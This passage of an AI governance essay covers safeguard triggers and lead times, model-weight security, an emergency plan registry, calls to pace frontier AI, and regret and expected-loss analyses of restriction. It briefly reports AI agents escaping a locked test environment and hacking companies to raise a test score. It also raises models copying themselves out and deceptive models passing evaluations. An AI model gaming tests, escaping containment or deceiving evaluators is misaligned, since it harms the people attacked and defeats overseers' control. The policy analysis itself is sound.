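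Anthropic's first policy had a rough substitute, a required sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the number, admitting that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The current policy allows for forecasts instead. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company used one in November 2026 to declare its automated-research threshold met. A forecast can provide an early trigger, but nobody can tell whether it is early enough without knowing how long the next safeguard will take.

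Companies could estimate how long safeguards take to develop. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which it says are not hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, so the work took about seven and a half months. An estimate like this for each major safeguard would connect the roadmap's dates to the policy's capability thresholds, because a planner could work back from a threshold to a starting date.

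A company can also reduce the allowance by slowing down without stopping. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days would help very little with a safeguard that takes months to build.

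Anthropic's commitments on outside review go further on paper than those in the Thames plan. The company must commission an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their own assessment. They have no veto. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether to proceed, sometimes with the board's approval.

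METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an early review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the review, the public would not have learned of this disagreement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

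### An illustrative pathway for securing model weights

The missing parts would not be hard to write down. The following pathway is an invented example, and all its numbers, including the lead times, are assumptions.

A company wants to stop foreign states from stealing a model that could do long research projects by itself. In the first stage, it keeps its present security, which would stop most criminals but probably not a well-funded state. It decides that this security will no longer be enough when its best model can complete projects that take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a working year. The signpost is the model's time horizon, which is the length of project, measured in a skilled person's working hours, that it completes in half its attempts. The time horizon doubles every four months, and evaluators can measure 2,000-hour projects.

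The company prepares two possible next stages:

- It could rebuild security across the whole organisation, which would take 18 months.
- It could move its most capable model to an isolated building with no internet connection, which would take six months. Only a few employees could use the model there, so research would slow down.

Because the signpost doubles instead of rising by a fixed amount each year, the coastal formula needs division in place of subtraction:

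trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) ÷ safety factor

With a safety factor of 2, which leaves one doubling to spare, the triggers are:

- Organisation-wide upgrade: 2,000 ÷ 2^(18 ÷ 4) ÷ 2 = about 44 hours
- Isolated building: 2,000 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 4) ÷ 2 = about 354 hours

The company starts the upgrade when the model's time horizon reaches 44 hours. If nothing changes, it finishes the work four months before the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours. A year after the work begins, the time horizon passes 354 hours, and the company then checks whether the upgrade will be ready in time. If so, it never has to use the isolated building.

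If the doubling time falls to three months just as the work starts, the model reaches 2,000 hours at 16.5 months, six weeks before the upgrade is ready. But the model passes 354 hours at nine months. If the company starts on the alternative stage, the isolated building, at that point, it can move the model there at 15 months, six weeks before the model reaches the 2,000-hour limit.

If the doubling time falls to two months, even the building opens a month late. The company then has to stop development for a month or accept the risk of theft. A pause is useful here because it has almost no lead time, and a company that rules it out has to start the other stages earlier. The company can also shorten the six months by choosing a site and ordering equipment in advance, as the coastal town does when it reserves land for a barrier it may never build.

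### When prevention fails

A thief may still succeed, and from then on the company can do little alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies focus on what a single firm can do to prevent harm and include no plan for a joint response. Drawing on robust decision making and adaptive pathways, he thinks they lack signposts from outside the company and responses that several organisations have agreed in advance. He also credits the companies with firm commitments to halt, but he relies on policy texts from 2023 to 2025, so his description overstates the commitment in Anthropic's current policy.

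Mengesha argues that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, though he doesn't want companies to put less effort into it. If each of 100 releases independently had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%. Companies also sort their thresholds by type of hazard, while a real emergency could involve several. A cyberattack could disable the safety procedures in a biological laboratory. A model could copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself, and nobody would be sure how dangerous it was. Companies, cloud providers and officials would then have to discuss for the first time what each could and would do.

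Other industries assign some of this work in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within fixed times. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of critical infrastructure. These systems developed over decades, and Mengesha doubts that AI policy can wait for the disasters that usually prompt governments to build them.

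Mengesha gives an economic reason why companies haven't filled the gap. A company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also preserve its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was. The experiments support his explanation better than his proposal, because telling companies how others plan to respond doesn't tell them where the threshold is.

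### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's remedy is a public register of emergency plans, the Scenario Response Registry. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write scenarios, each with a specified harm. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for each. A filing would state the threshold at which the organisation would act, what it would do, and what money, staff or equipment it had set aside. Filings would be dated and follow a single format so that the public authority running the registry could compare them. The scenarios could be widely available while access to the filings was limited to the organisations involved.

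Suppose the panel writes a scenario in which thieves run a stolen model on rented computers. The AI company's plan is to ask cloud providers to find the model and stop it within an hour. The largest cloud provider plans to search its customers' machines only after a court order, and the agency that would request the order has nobody on duty at weekends. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but if the theft happened on a Saturday, the model could run undisturbed until Monday. The registry's staff would look for gaps like this when they compared the filings. They would also test the plans in regular drills, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

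Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, so that participants take the plans seriously. An organisation could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was reached. The authority would continually update each participant's score and use it to decide how closely to audit them and how much capital they had to hold.

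The bond could easily discourage strict triggers, because a company that filed a strict, measurable one would be more likely to lose its money than a company that filed a vague one it could always deny having reached. The panel would therefore have to score both how demanding a trigger was and whether the company obeyed it, and companies would lobby hard over the scoring. Mengesha himself warns that regulated companies or ambitious officials could capture the choice of scenarios. He also expects some organisations to file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and others to treat a filed plan as all the preparation they need.

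He would start with something much smaller: a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises. One country or two allies could set this up, using compatible formats so that others could join later. Even a voluntary version could reveal that nobody was on duty at the weekend. It would be less likely to reveal what a company would do if an emergency required it to withdraw its most profitable model, because companies have little reason to volunteer that.

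## The case for strong action before the warning signs appear

Emergency plans, capability thresholds and expert agencies help only if the warning comes long enough before the disaster. In March 2025, Clark thought his own "no regret" actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived as early as 2026 or 2027.

He gave three examples of stronger steps, which he called "regretful" because they would probably turn out to be mistakes if powerful AI took longer:

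- AI companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees' work miserable. Research would slow down, and the companies might abandon the precautions once people tired of them.
- Governments could require outside testing before every release. This would add friction to AI development and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill.
- People worried about a particular misuse could publicise or even demonstrate it to get politicians' attention. If the misuse never came, politicians would be slower to believe the next warning, and the publicity might also give somebody the idea.

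Clark left open whether to take any of these steps. On a short timeline, the steps would have to start before anyone could know whether they were necessary.

### Dangers that nobody is watching for

Planners can choose a signpost only if they know roughly what could go wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a case in which experts didn't. In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not react, and they had no sign of the mistake until the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

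Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to revise the plan.

Nielsen fears that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could uncover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while institutions would develop defences no faster than they do now. He acknowledges that well-informed people disagree strongly about this. Castle Bravo shows that a technology can cause a disaster without warning, but it is not evidence that AI will do so.

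Some warning signs have already appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. Someone who prefers to wait for triggers could fairly argue that this incident was one, and that people responded to it. Whether they responded early enough depends on how much time is left.

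### The calls to slow down

Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

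The employees wanted the world to be able to slow or stop automated research, but did not say when it should do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their request is therefore as close to Winter and Bullock's preparations as to the case for immediate restriction. One signatory warned that a bad version of what they asked for could make things worse.

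In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called for companies to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack worried him because agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

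His plan had three parts:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first part immediately. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but he didn't want to halt training or technical progress. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

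On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and would let regulators block unsafe models. The head of Clark's own company was therefore proposing the compulsory testing that Clark had called regretful. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said no safety incident had caused the delay.

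OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It called for limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as they gained confidence in their safeguards and as human abilities grew. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

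### Opposition from both sides

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each objection assumes that a slowdown would benefit the other country.

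Congress could act without the president's support, but only with difficulty. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Even if every Democrat voted for a strict law, overriding a veto would take the votes of up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin also cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

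Other opponents distrust the companies' motives. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* argues that a slower pace would protect the leading companies from challengers and that industry self-regulation could create a cartel. The leaders' enthusiasm fits this explanation, but it would also fit genuine fear. OpenAI's September pause is some evidence of fear, because the company lost time against its closest rivals.

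On the other side, campaigners think slowing down is far too little. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that reaching superintelligence more slowly leads to the same extinction risk, and wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide while allowing other AI development. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to that effect in September. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

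Several specialists also doubted that Amodei's plan would work. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock liked many of the proposals but didn't trust Anthropic to support them. He said the only federal bill it had backed would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent.

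### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The disagreement over strong action is partly about the decision rule. Suppose a government can either wait or restrict AI development. If it waits and a catastrophe comes, it loses *L*. If it restricts development and no catastrophe would have come, it forgoes benefits worth *F*. With *L* at 1,000 and *F* at 100, the regrets are:

| Option | Catastrophe would come | Catastrophe would not come | Worst regret |
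|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The table assumes that restriction always prevents the catastrophe. The first column includes no forgone benefits because the catastrophe would have destroyed them.

Savage's rule picks restriction because 1,000 is larger than 100. It makes the same choice whenever *L* exceeds *F*, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

Expected loss does depend on the probability, *p*. Waiting loses *p* × *L* on average, and restriction loses (1 − *p*) × *F*. Restriction is therefore better when:

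*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*L* + *F*)

With these figures, the threshold is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. At 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 100 and restriction has one of 90. Someone who put the chance at 5% would prefer to wait, because waiting would then have an expected loss of 50 and restriction one of 95.

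Hubinger's position just above the line means little, because the line is based on invented losses. Counting lives instead puts the line much lower. About 60 million people die each year. If a two-year delay in AI held back medicine that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 12 million more people would die. Amodei has reason to take such losses seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.15% chance of preventing extinction.

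These thresholds assume that the restriction prevents the catastrophe, but a restriction in one country may achieve little if others carry on. If it would avert only a fraction *e* of catastrophes, the threshold becomes *F* ÷ (*eL* + *F*). When *e* is one in five, the threshold in the first example rises from 9.1% to 33%, while the threshold in the example with lives rises only to about 0.7%. This explains why even people who are very worried about AI may oppose a unilateral pause and support an international one.

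### When the losses have no limit

Some people regard human extinction as an unlimited loss because it would also end every future generation. As *L* grows, the threshold falls. With *F* still at 100, it is 1% when *L* is 10,000 and 0.01% when *L* is a million. If *L* has no limit, any probability above zero justifies restriction, so a one-in-a-billion risk leads to the same decision as a one-in-two risk. More research on the probability could change the decision only by showing that the risk is exactly zero.

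An unlimited loss also makes it impossible to compare restrictions. Suppose one restriction cuts the risk from 10% to 1% and another cuts it only to 9.9%. Both leave an unlimited expected loss, so the calculation can't show that the first is better.

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that hampering AI might prevent people from developing the tools to stop a pandemic or an asteroid strike. If these lost benefits raise *F* to 10,000 while *L* stays at 1,000, waiting is the better choice under Savage's rule, and restriction has the lower expected loss only above a probability of about 91%. If both losses are unlimited, neither rule gives an answer.

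A rival's lead has a similar effect. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that valued the loss from a rival's lead at 2,000, on top of the 100 in forgone benefits, would restrict its own companies only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 68%.

Both objections apply more strongly to a permanent ban than to a short delay. For a short delay to do the harm they describe, an asteroid that AI could have deflected would have to arrive before the delayed technology was ready, or a rival would have to catch up during the pause. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would reduce the risk of a rival catching up by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by protecting models against theft.

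In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he believes the American lead is larger than Amodei does. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it. The answer would be useful because such a pause would remove the worry about rivals, leaving only the forgone benefits to weigh against the danger.

### How climate planners handle the worst cases

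Climate planners also face outcomes that are terrible, possibly irreversible and hard to estimate the probability of. The IPCC calls outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact" when their probability is low or not well known but their effects could be severe. In its 2021 assessment, it gave a likely range for average sea-level rise by 2100 that reached about 1 metre under very high emissions. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists know too little about how ice sheets might break up.

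Lempert and colleagues connect the panel's treatment of such outcomes with methods for deep uncertainty and with "storylines", which describe how an extreme event could unfold but don't estimate its probability.

Planners don't usually build for the highest of these figures straight away. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames uses the extreme figure of 2.7 m to check today's choices. If a cheap defence would leave London unable to respond to a 2.7 m rise, the agency can reject it or reserve the land for a larger one, even without knowing how likely that rise is.

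This approach relies on the extreme case taking decades to develop and on somebody surviving to use the reserved land. If a flood destroyed much of London, the deaths would be irreversible, but the rest of the country could still rebuild and learn from the disaster. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could carry out the later stages of the plan.

Adaptive planning can recommend immediate action when lead times are long. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello. If a law takes two years and the botnet Amodei fears could be possible in 6 to 12 months, work on the law should have started 12 to 18 months before he made that forecast. A planner who accepted the forecast would start immediately and ask companies to slow down in the meantime. The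 forecast is one executive's judgement, and he wrote it shortly after a frightening incident. But a planner checking for dangerous gaps can act on it if it is merely plausible, provided that the temporary slowdown has only small downsides.

### Restrictions between waiting and a ban

Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. The two-option table has this fault. Adding a third option, restricting development for two years while researchers look for the danger, makes the comparison more realistic.

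Suppose society forgoes benefits worth 10 during the two years of restriction. If a catastrophe would happen without the restriction, researchers have a 50% chance of discovering this in time, and the government then keeps the restriction. If they find nothing, the government lifts it. The researchers never raise a false alarm.

| Option | Loss if catastrophe would come | Loss if it would not | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 10% |
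|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Restrict for two years | 500 | 10 | 34.5 | 59 |
| Restrict indefinitely | 0 | 100 | 95 | 90 |

The indefinite restriction is still the best choice under Savage's rule. But the two-year restriction has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 2% and 15%. The person who puts the risk at 5% and wanted to wait now prefers it, and so does the person who puts the risk at 10% and wanted the indefinite restriction, even though they still disagree about the risk.

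They do have to agree that the time would be useful. For both of them, the two-year restriction is the best choice only if it gives researchers at least a 19% chance of finding the danger. If researchers would learn nothing, the restriction only postpones the catastrophe. In 2023, Amodei similarly wondered what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause.

The size of the forgone benefit depends on what stops. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using the current ones, whose benefits they have barely begun to exploit. The main proposals differ in what they would stop and in what would end the restriction:

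| Restriction | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Main training of one model, while smaller research continues | At least six weeks pass and the company is satisfied with its progress on security |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Using a new model to develop its successors | 60 to 90 days pass |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Progress past each capability threshold | Developers demonstrate adequate safeguards |
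| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | Comprehensive federal rules are in place |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Nothing |

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt endorses a call to stop work on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Specialists disagree so much now that such a moratorium could easily last for decades, and its supporters should weigh the drawbacks of a pause that long.

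A waiting period has the opposite weakness, because it ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. OpenAI's limits would avoid this by tying progress to evidence of safety. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, regulators would have to either keep the limits indefinitely or lift them on weak evidence, which would give the company official approval to continue.

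Anthropic's delay is too recent to show how much researchers can learn in a pause. The company has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, according to UA.News, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. That should make its models harder to steal, but it does much less to help researchers tell whether a model is deceiving them.

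## Whether the measures called no-regret deserve the name

People who can't agree on how tightly to restrict AI could still begin with measures that none of them would regret. Climate planners have proposed such measures for decades, but some adaptation researchers think it is too strong to claim that no one will regret them.

### Criticism from adaptation researchers

Mending a town's leaks can pay for itself and still be a worse use of the money than buying pumps. The problem grows when a council has several such measures to fund. Suppose it has 10 million to spend and finds eight small projects that each cost 1.25 million and return 1.5 million in every future. All eight are no-regret, and together they return 2 million more than they cost. But if the council funds them all, it has nothing left for a 10 million flood wall that would save 60 million under a high sea-level rise. If the sea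 rises that far, the town will be 48 million worse off than if it had built the wall.

The label also doesn't show whose losses count. In California, engineers lined part of the All-American Canal with concrete to stop it leaking. The repair was a loss for farmers across the border in Mexico, who had been pumping up the leaked water.

Researchers call a measure maladaptive if it unintentionally makes people more vulnerable to climate change or moves the danger to somebody else. Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, distinguish this from failed adaptation, which does no significant harm. Most measures fall between clear success and maladaptation, so they place measures on a continuum using six criteria. These concern ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, wider social change, people on low incomes, women and girls, and marginalised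 ethnic groups. Assessments of the same measure can differ depending on who makes them, when, and over how large an area.

Another criticism is that the label favours small measures, since few large projects pay off even if the climate stays the same. Small measures may soon reach their limits. Better building rules, for example, can be worth having and still leave a town unprepared for a metre of sea-level rise. People who have taken one precaution also often lose interest in the next, which psychologists call single-action bias.

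Watkiss and colleagues have a good reply to this last criticism. They treat low-regret measures as the first stage of a plan that also builds resilience into other government projects and begins preparing for long-term problems. The critics also support such steps, as long as planners have worked out what comes next.

The other objections have partial answers. A council can rank its projects by their returns instead of approving every project labelled no-regret, and it can compensate the people who lose. These answers do more to justify adopting the measures than to justify calling them no-regret. Anyone who uses the term should say which futures they considered, what else the money could have bought, and whose losses they counted.

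AI policy already has examples of measures called "no-regret" that some people might regret. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) lists "no-regret" strategies for businesses, drawn partly from conversations with chief strategy officers. One is investing in "agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. A clerk who lost a job to the new system might regret that investment in all four futures, even if the company gained from it in each.

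### Seven AI measures in four futures

Clark, Winter and Bullock, and the other writers who want governments to prepare early propose many of the same measures. Seven of them face a fair test if the futures include some in which the feared danger never comes:

- Progress stalls. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The scenario has this happening in 2026, which was too early, but a later stall is possible.
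- Progress is gradual. The British government has a "slow burn" scenario for 2030, in which people use AI widely but legal, social and safety constraints limit what it may do by itself. The economy gains little, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.
- Progress is fast and people misuse it. Criminals or hostile states use AI to attack computer networks or build weapons.
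- Progress is fast and developers lose control. This resembles "Take-Off", the fifth scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other.

Most of these measures are hardest to justify if AI progress stalls, because their supporters mainly fear systems more capable than today's. In that case, a measure's benefits must come from its effects on the AI people already use, and they must be large enough to justify its expense.

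| Measure | Cost | Benefit if progress stalls | Who would regret it, and why | Fairest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | At least $84 million a year, in Fist and colleagues' proposal for CAISI | Agencies can check the AI products they buy | Anyone who trusts a dangerous model because it passed a test | Low-regret |
| Security of model weights | Engineers, equipment and slower research, mostly at the companies' expense | Ordinary thieves find it harder to steal software and customer data | Companies that prepared for spies who never came; supporters of open models | No-regret for basic security, low-regret at best for protection against states |
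| Whistleblower protection | Little public money; some legal disputes for companies | Employees can report faults that a company hides | Companies that face false accusations or leaks | Close to no-regret |
| Incident reporting | From $12,500 to $25 million a year, on the assumptions below | Companies learn from each other's failures | Small companies, if the rule covers them | Low-regret |
| Economic monitoring | A fraction of the roughly $700 million a year that the US spends on labour statistics | Officials understand the next recession better | People and companies who don't want to share their data | No-regret for most people |
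| Technical hiring | $60 million a year for 200 specialists, if each costs $300,000 | Specialists can repair the government's other computer systems | Employers who lose the specialists | Low-regret |
| Chips and power | $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Electricity and ordinary chips still find buyers | People who want AI to develop more slowly; taxpayers, if factories stand idle | Depends on what people want from AI |

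An evaluation centre is a modest expense. Britain started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. If American agencies spent $10 billion a year on AI products, a centre costing $84 million would pay for itself by saving them 0.84% of that, perhaps by rejecting a chatbot that gave benefit claimants wrong answers. But a team hired to test for biological weapons would be poorly suited to this work. If AI advances quickly and criminals misuse it, early warning from that same team could be worth many times its cost. Loss of control is one of the futures that best justify having a centre, but the centre could do harm in that future, because a deceptive model could pass the tests and officials might then trust it more than they would have trusted an untested one.

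Stricter security rules take up researchers' time, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget. If they take up 5% of the time of a company's 1,000 researchers, the company loses the work of 50 of them whether or not a thief tries to break in. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, small, cheap models run locally, so a secret model might be worth little more than a free one. The company would still need to keep out ordinary criminals, but would have wasted the extra money it spent on keeping out foreign intelligence services. In both fast scenarios, that extra protection could matter a great deal, because it would make a model harder to steal and might also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Supporters of open models would object if the rules discouraged companies from publishing weights.

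Whistleblower protection needs no laboratory and hardly any staff. If AI progress stalled, companies might be tempted to exaggerate what their products could do, and an employee could warn officials that a hospital's diagnostic system made more mistakes than its maker admitted. A confidential channel would limit leaks of trade secrets. The measure may be weakest in the loss-of-control future, because fewer employees will be able to notice problems as AI takes over research.

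Whether incident reporting is a no-regret measure depends mostly on who has to report. If 10,000 companies each filed five reports a year at $500 a report, they would spend $25 million a year. Five frontier companies filing at the same rate would spend $12,500, but officials would not hear about failures at hospitals and banks, the failures they would most need to know about if progress stalls. If progress is fast, reports help only when small accidents come before the large one. Reports are also useless unless someone competent reads them, so incident reporting depends on hiring technical staff.

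The best argument for hiring specialists is that they can move to other work if the forecasts are wrong. Their scarcity is a bigger problem than their salaries, which are the usual objection. If a researcher leaves a company's safety team for a ministry, the company's models may become more dangerous even as the government becomes better informed. The costs in the table also overlap, because some of the 200 specialists would work in the evaluation centre.

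### Watching the economy

Economic monitoring has the strongest claim to be called no-regret, because governments already lack the figures they need. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, campaign groups and researchers, gives an example in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026). American employers named AI as the leading reason for job cuts in every month of the first half of 2026, and blamed it for more than 100,000 layoffs. But some may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic and using AI as an excuse. Without better figures, a government can't tell whether it faces a new problem caused by AI or a familiar one caused by overhiring.

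At a workshop in Brussels in June, economists, civil servants and campaigners ranked the indicators they most wanted, with four at the top: vacancies for junior jobs, each occupation's exposure to AI and use of it, changes in firms' structure caused by AI, and labour's share of national income. Social Europe's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that the evidence on adoption still comes from what people and companies say about themselves. AI companies hold better records of use, and the article calls for a law giving researchers access to them.

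The possible futures differ so much that it would help to know early which one is happening. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three for the United States. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to the unemployment rate. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

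Better data would be useful even if AI had no effect on jobs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) also recommends investing in benefits systems and payment infrastructure, and notes that governments struggled to distribute relief during the pandemic because they lacked these systems. Governments will need them in the next recession, whatever causes it. Some people would still object to officials collecting more information about their work, and a government could misuse it. For them, collecting the data has a drawback however AI affects jobs, even if the data is used as intended.

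### Chips and power stations

Clark also put investment in chip manufacturing and electricity on his "no regret" list. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether this investment is good.

Suppose a government spends 10 billion on a power station and a chip factory. Their ordinary output, such as electricity for homes and chips for cars, is worth 12 billion in any future. If AI progress is fast, they also make powerful AI arrive six months earlier. One voter wants AI sooner and values those six months at 20 billion. Another thinks society needs the time to prepare and counts those six months as a loss of 20 billion.

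| Net benefit, in billions | Progress stalls | Progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Voter who wants faster progress | +2 | +22 |
| Voter who wants slower progress | +2 | −18 |

The investment is no-regret for the first voter, but the second would gain from it only if AI stalled, and would lose 18 billion in the future that worries them most. Better forecasts couldn't settle this, because the two voters disagree about how to value the outcome. Such disagreement is one of the three sources of deep uncertainty.

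The first voter's result also depends on how much the ordinary output is worth. If it were worth only 6 billion, both voters would lose 4 billion in a stall, and the investment would no longer be no-regret for either. Power stations are safer in this respect than AI chips, since almost any buyer can use electricity, while specialised chips soon go out of date.

Private companies are already making a much larger bet. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and predicts a crash that will hit retirement savings, so people who never chose to invest in AI could bear some of the losses. It also warns that data centres could push up energy costs, which is a reason to build more power stations if the data centres will be built anyway.

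The companies evidently expect something better. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter's calculation of what would justify so much spending. They assume that companies keep building data centres until one more would earn no profit. On that assumption, the spending implies a 170% rise in AI-sector productivity and a GDP between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The calculation shows what investors would have to believe, which is weak evidence that such growth will happen, but it does suggest how much they would regret a stall.

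Someone who wants slower AI progress might still accept a new chip factory if it only replaced chips that would otherwise have come from Taiwan. The factory would then change where the world's chips are made, but not how many. Its effect on the pace of AI would be close to zero, and that person could support it for its other benefits.

### The Washington workshop

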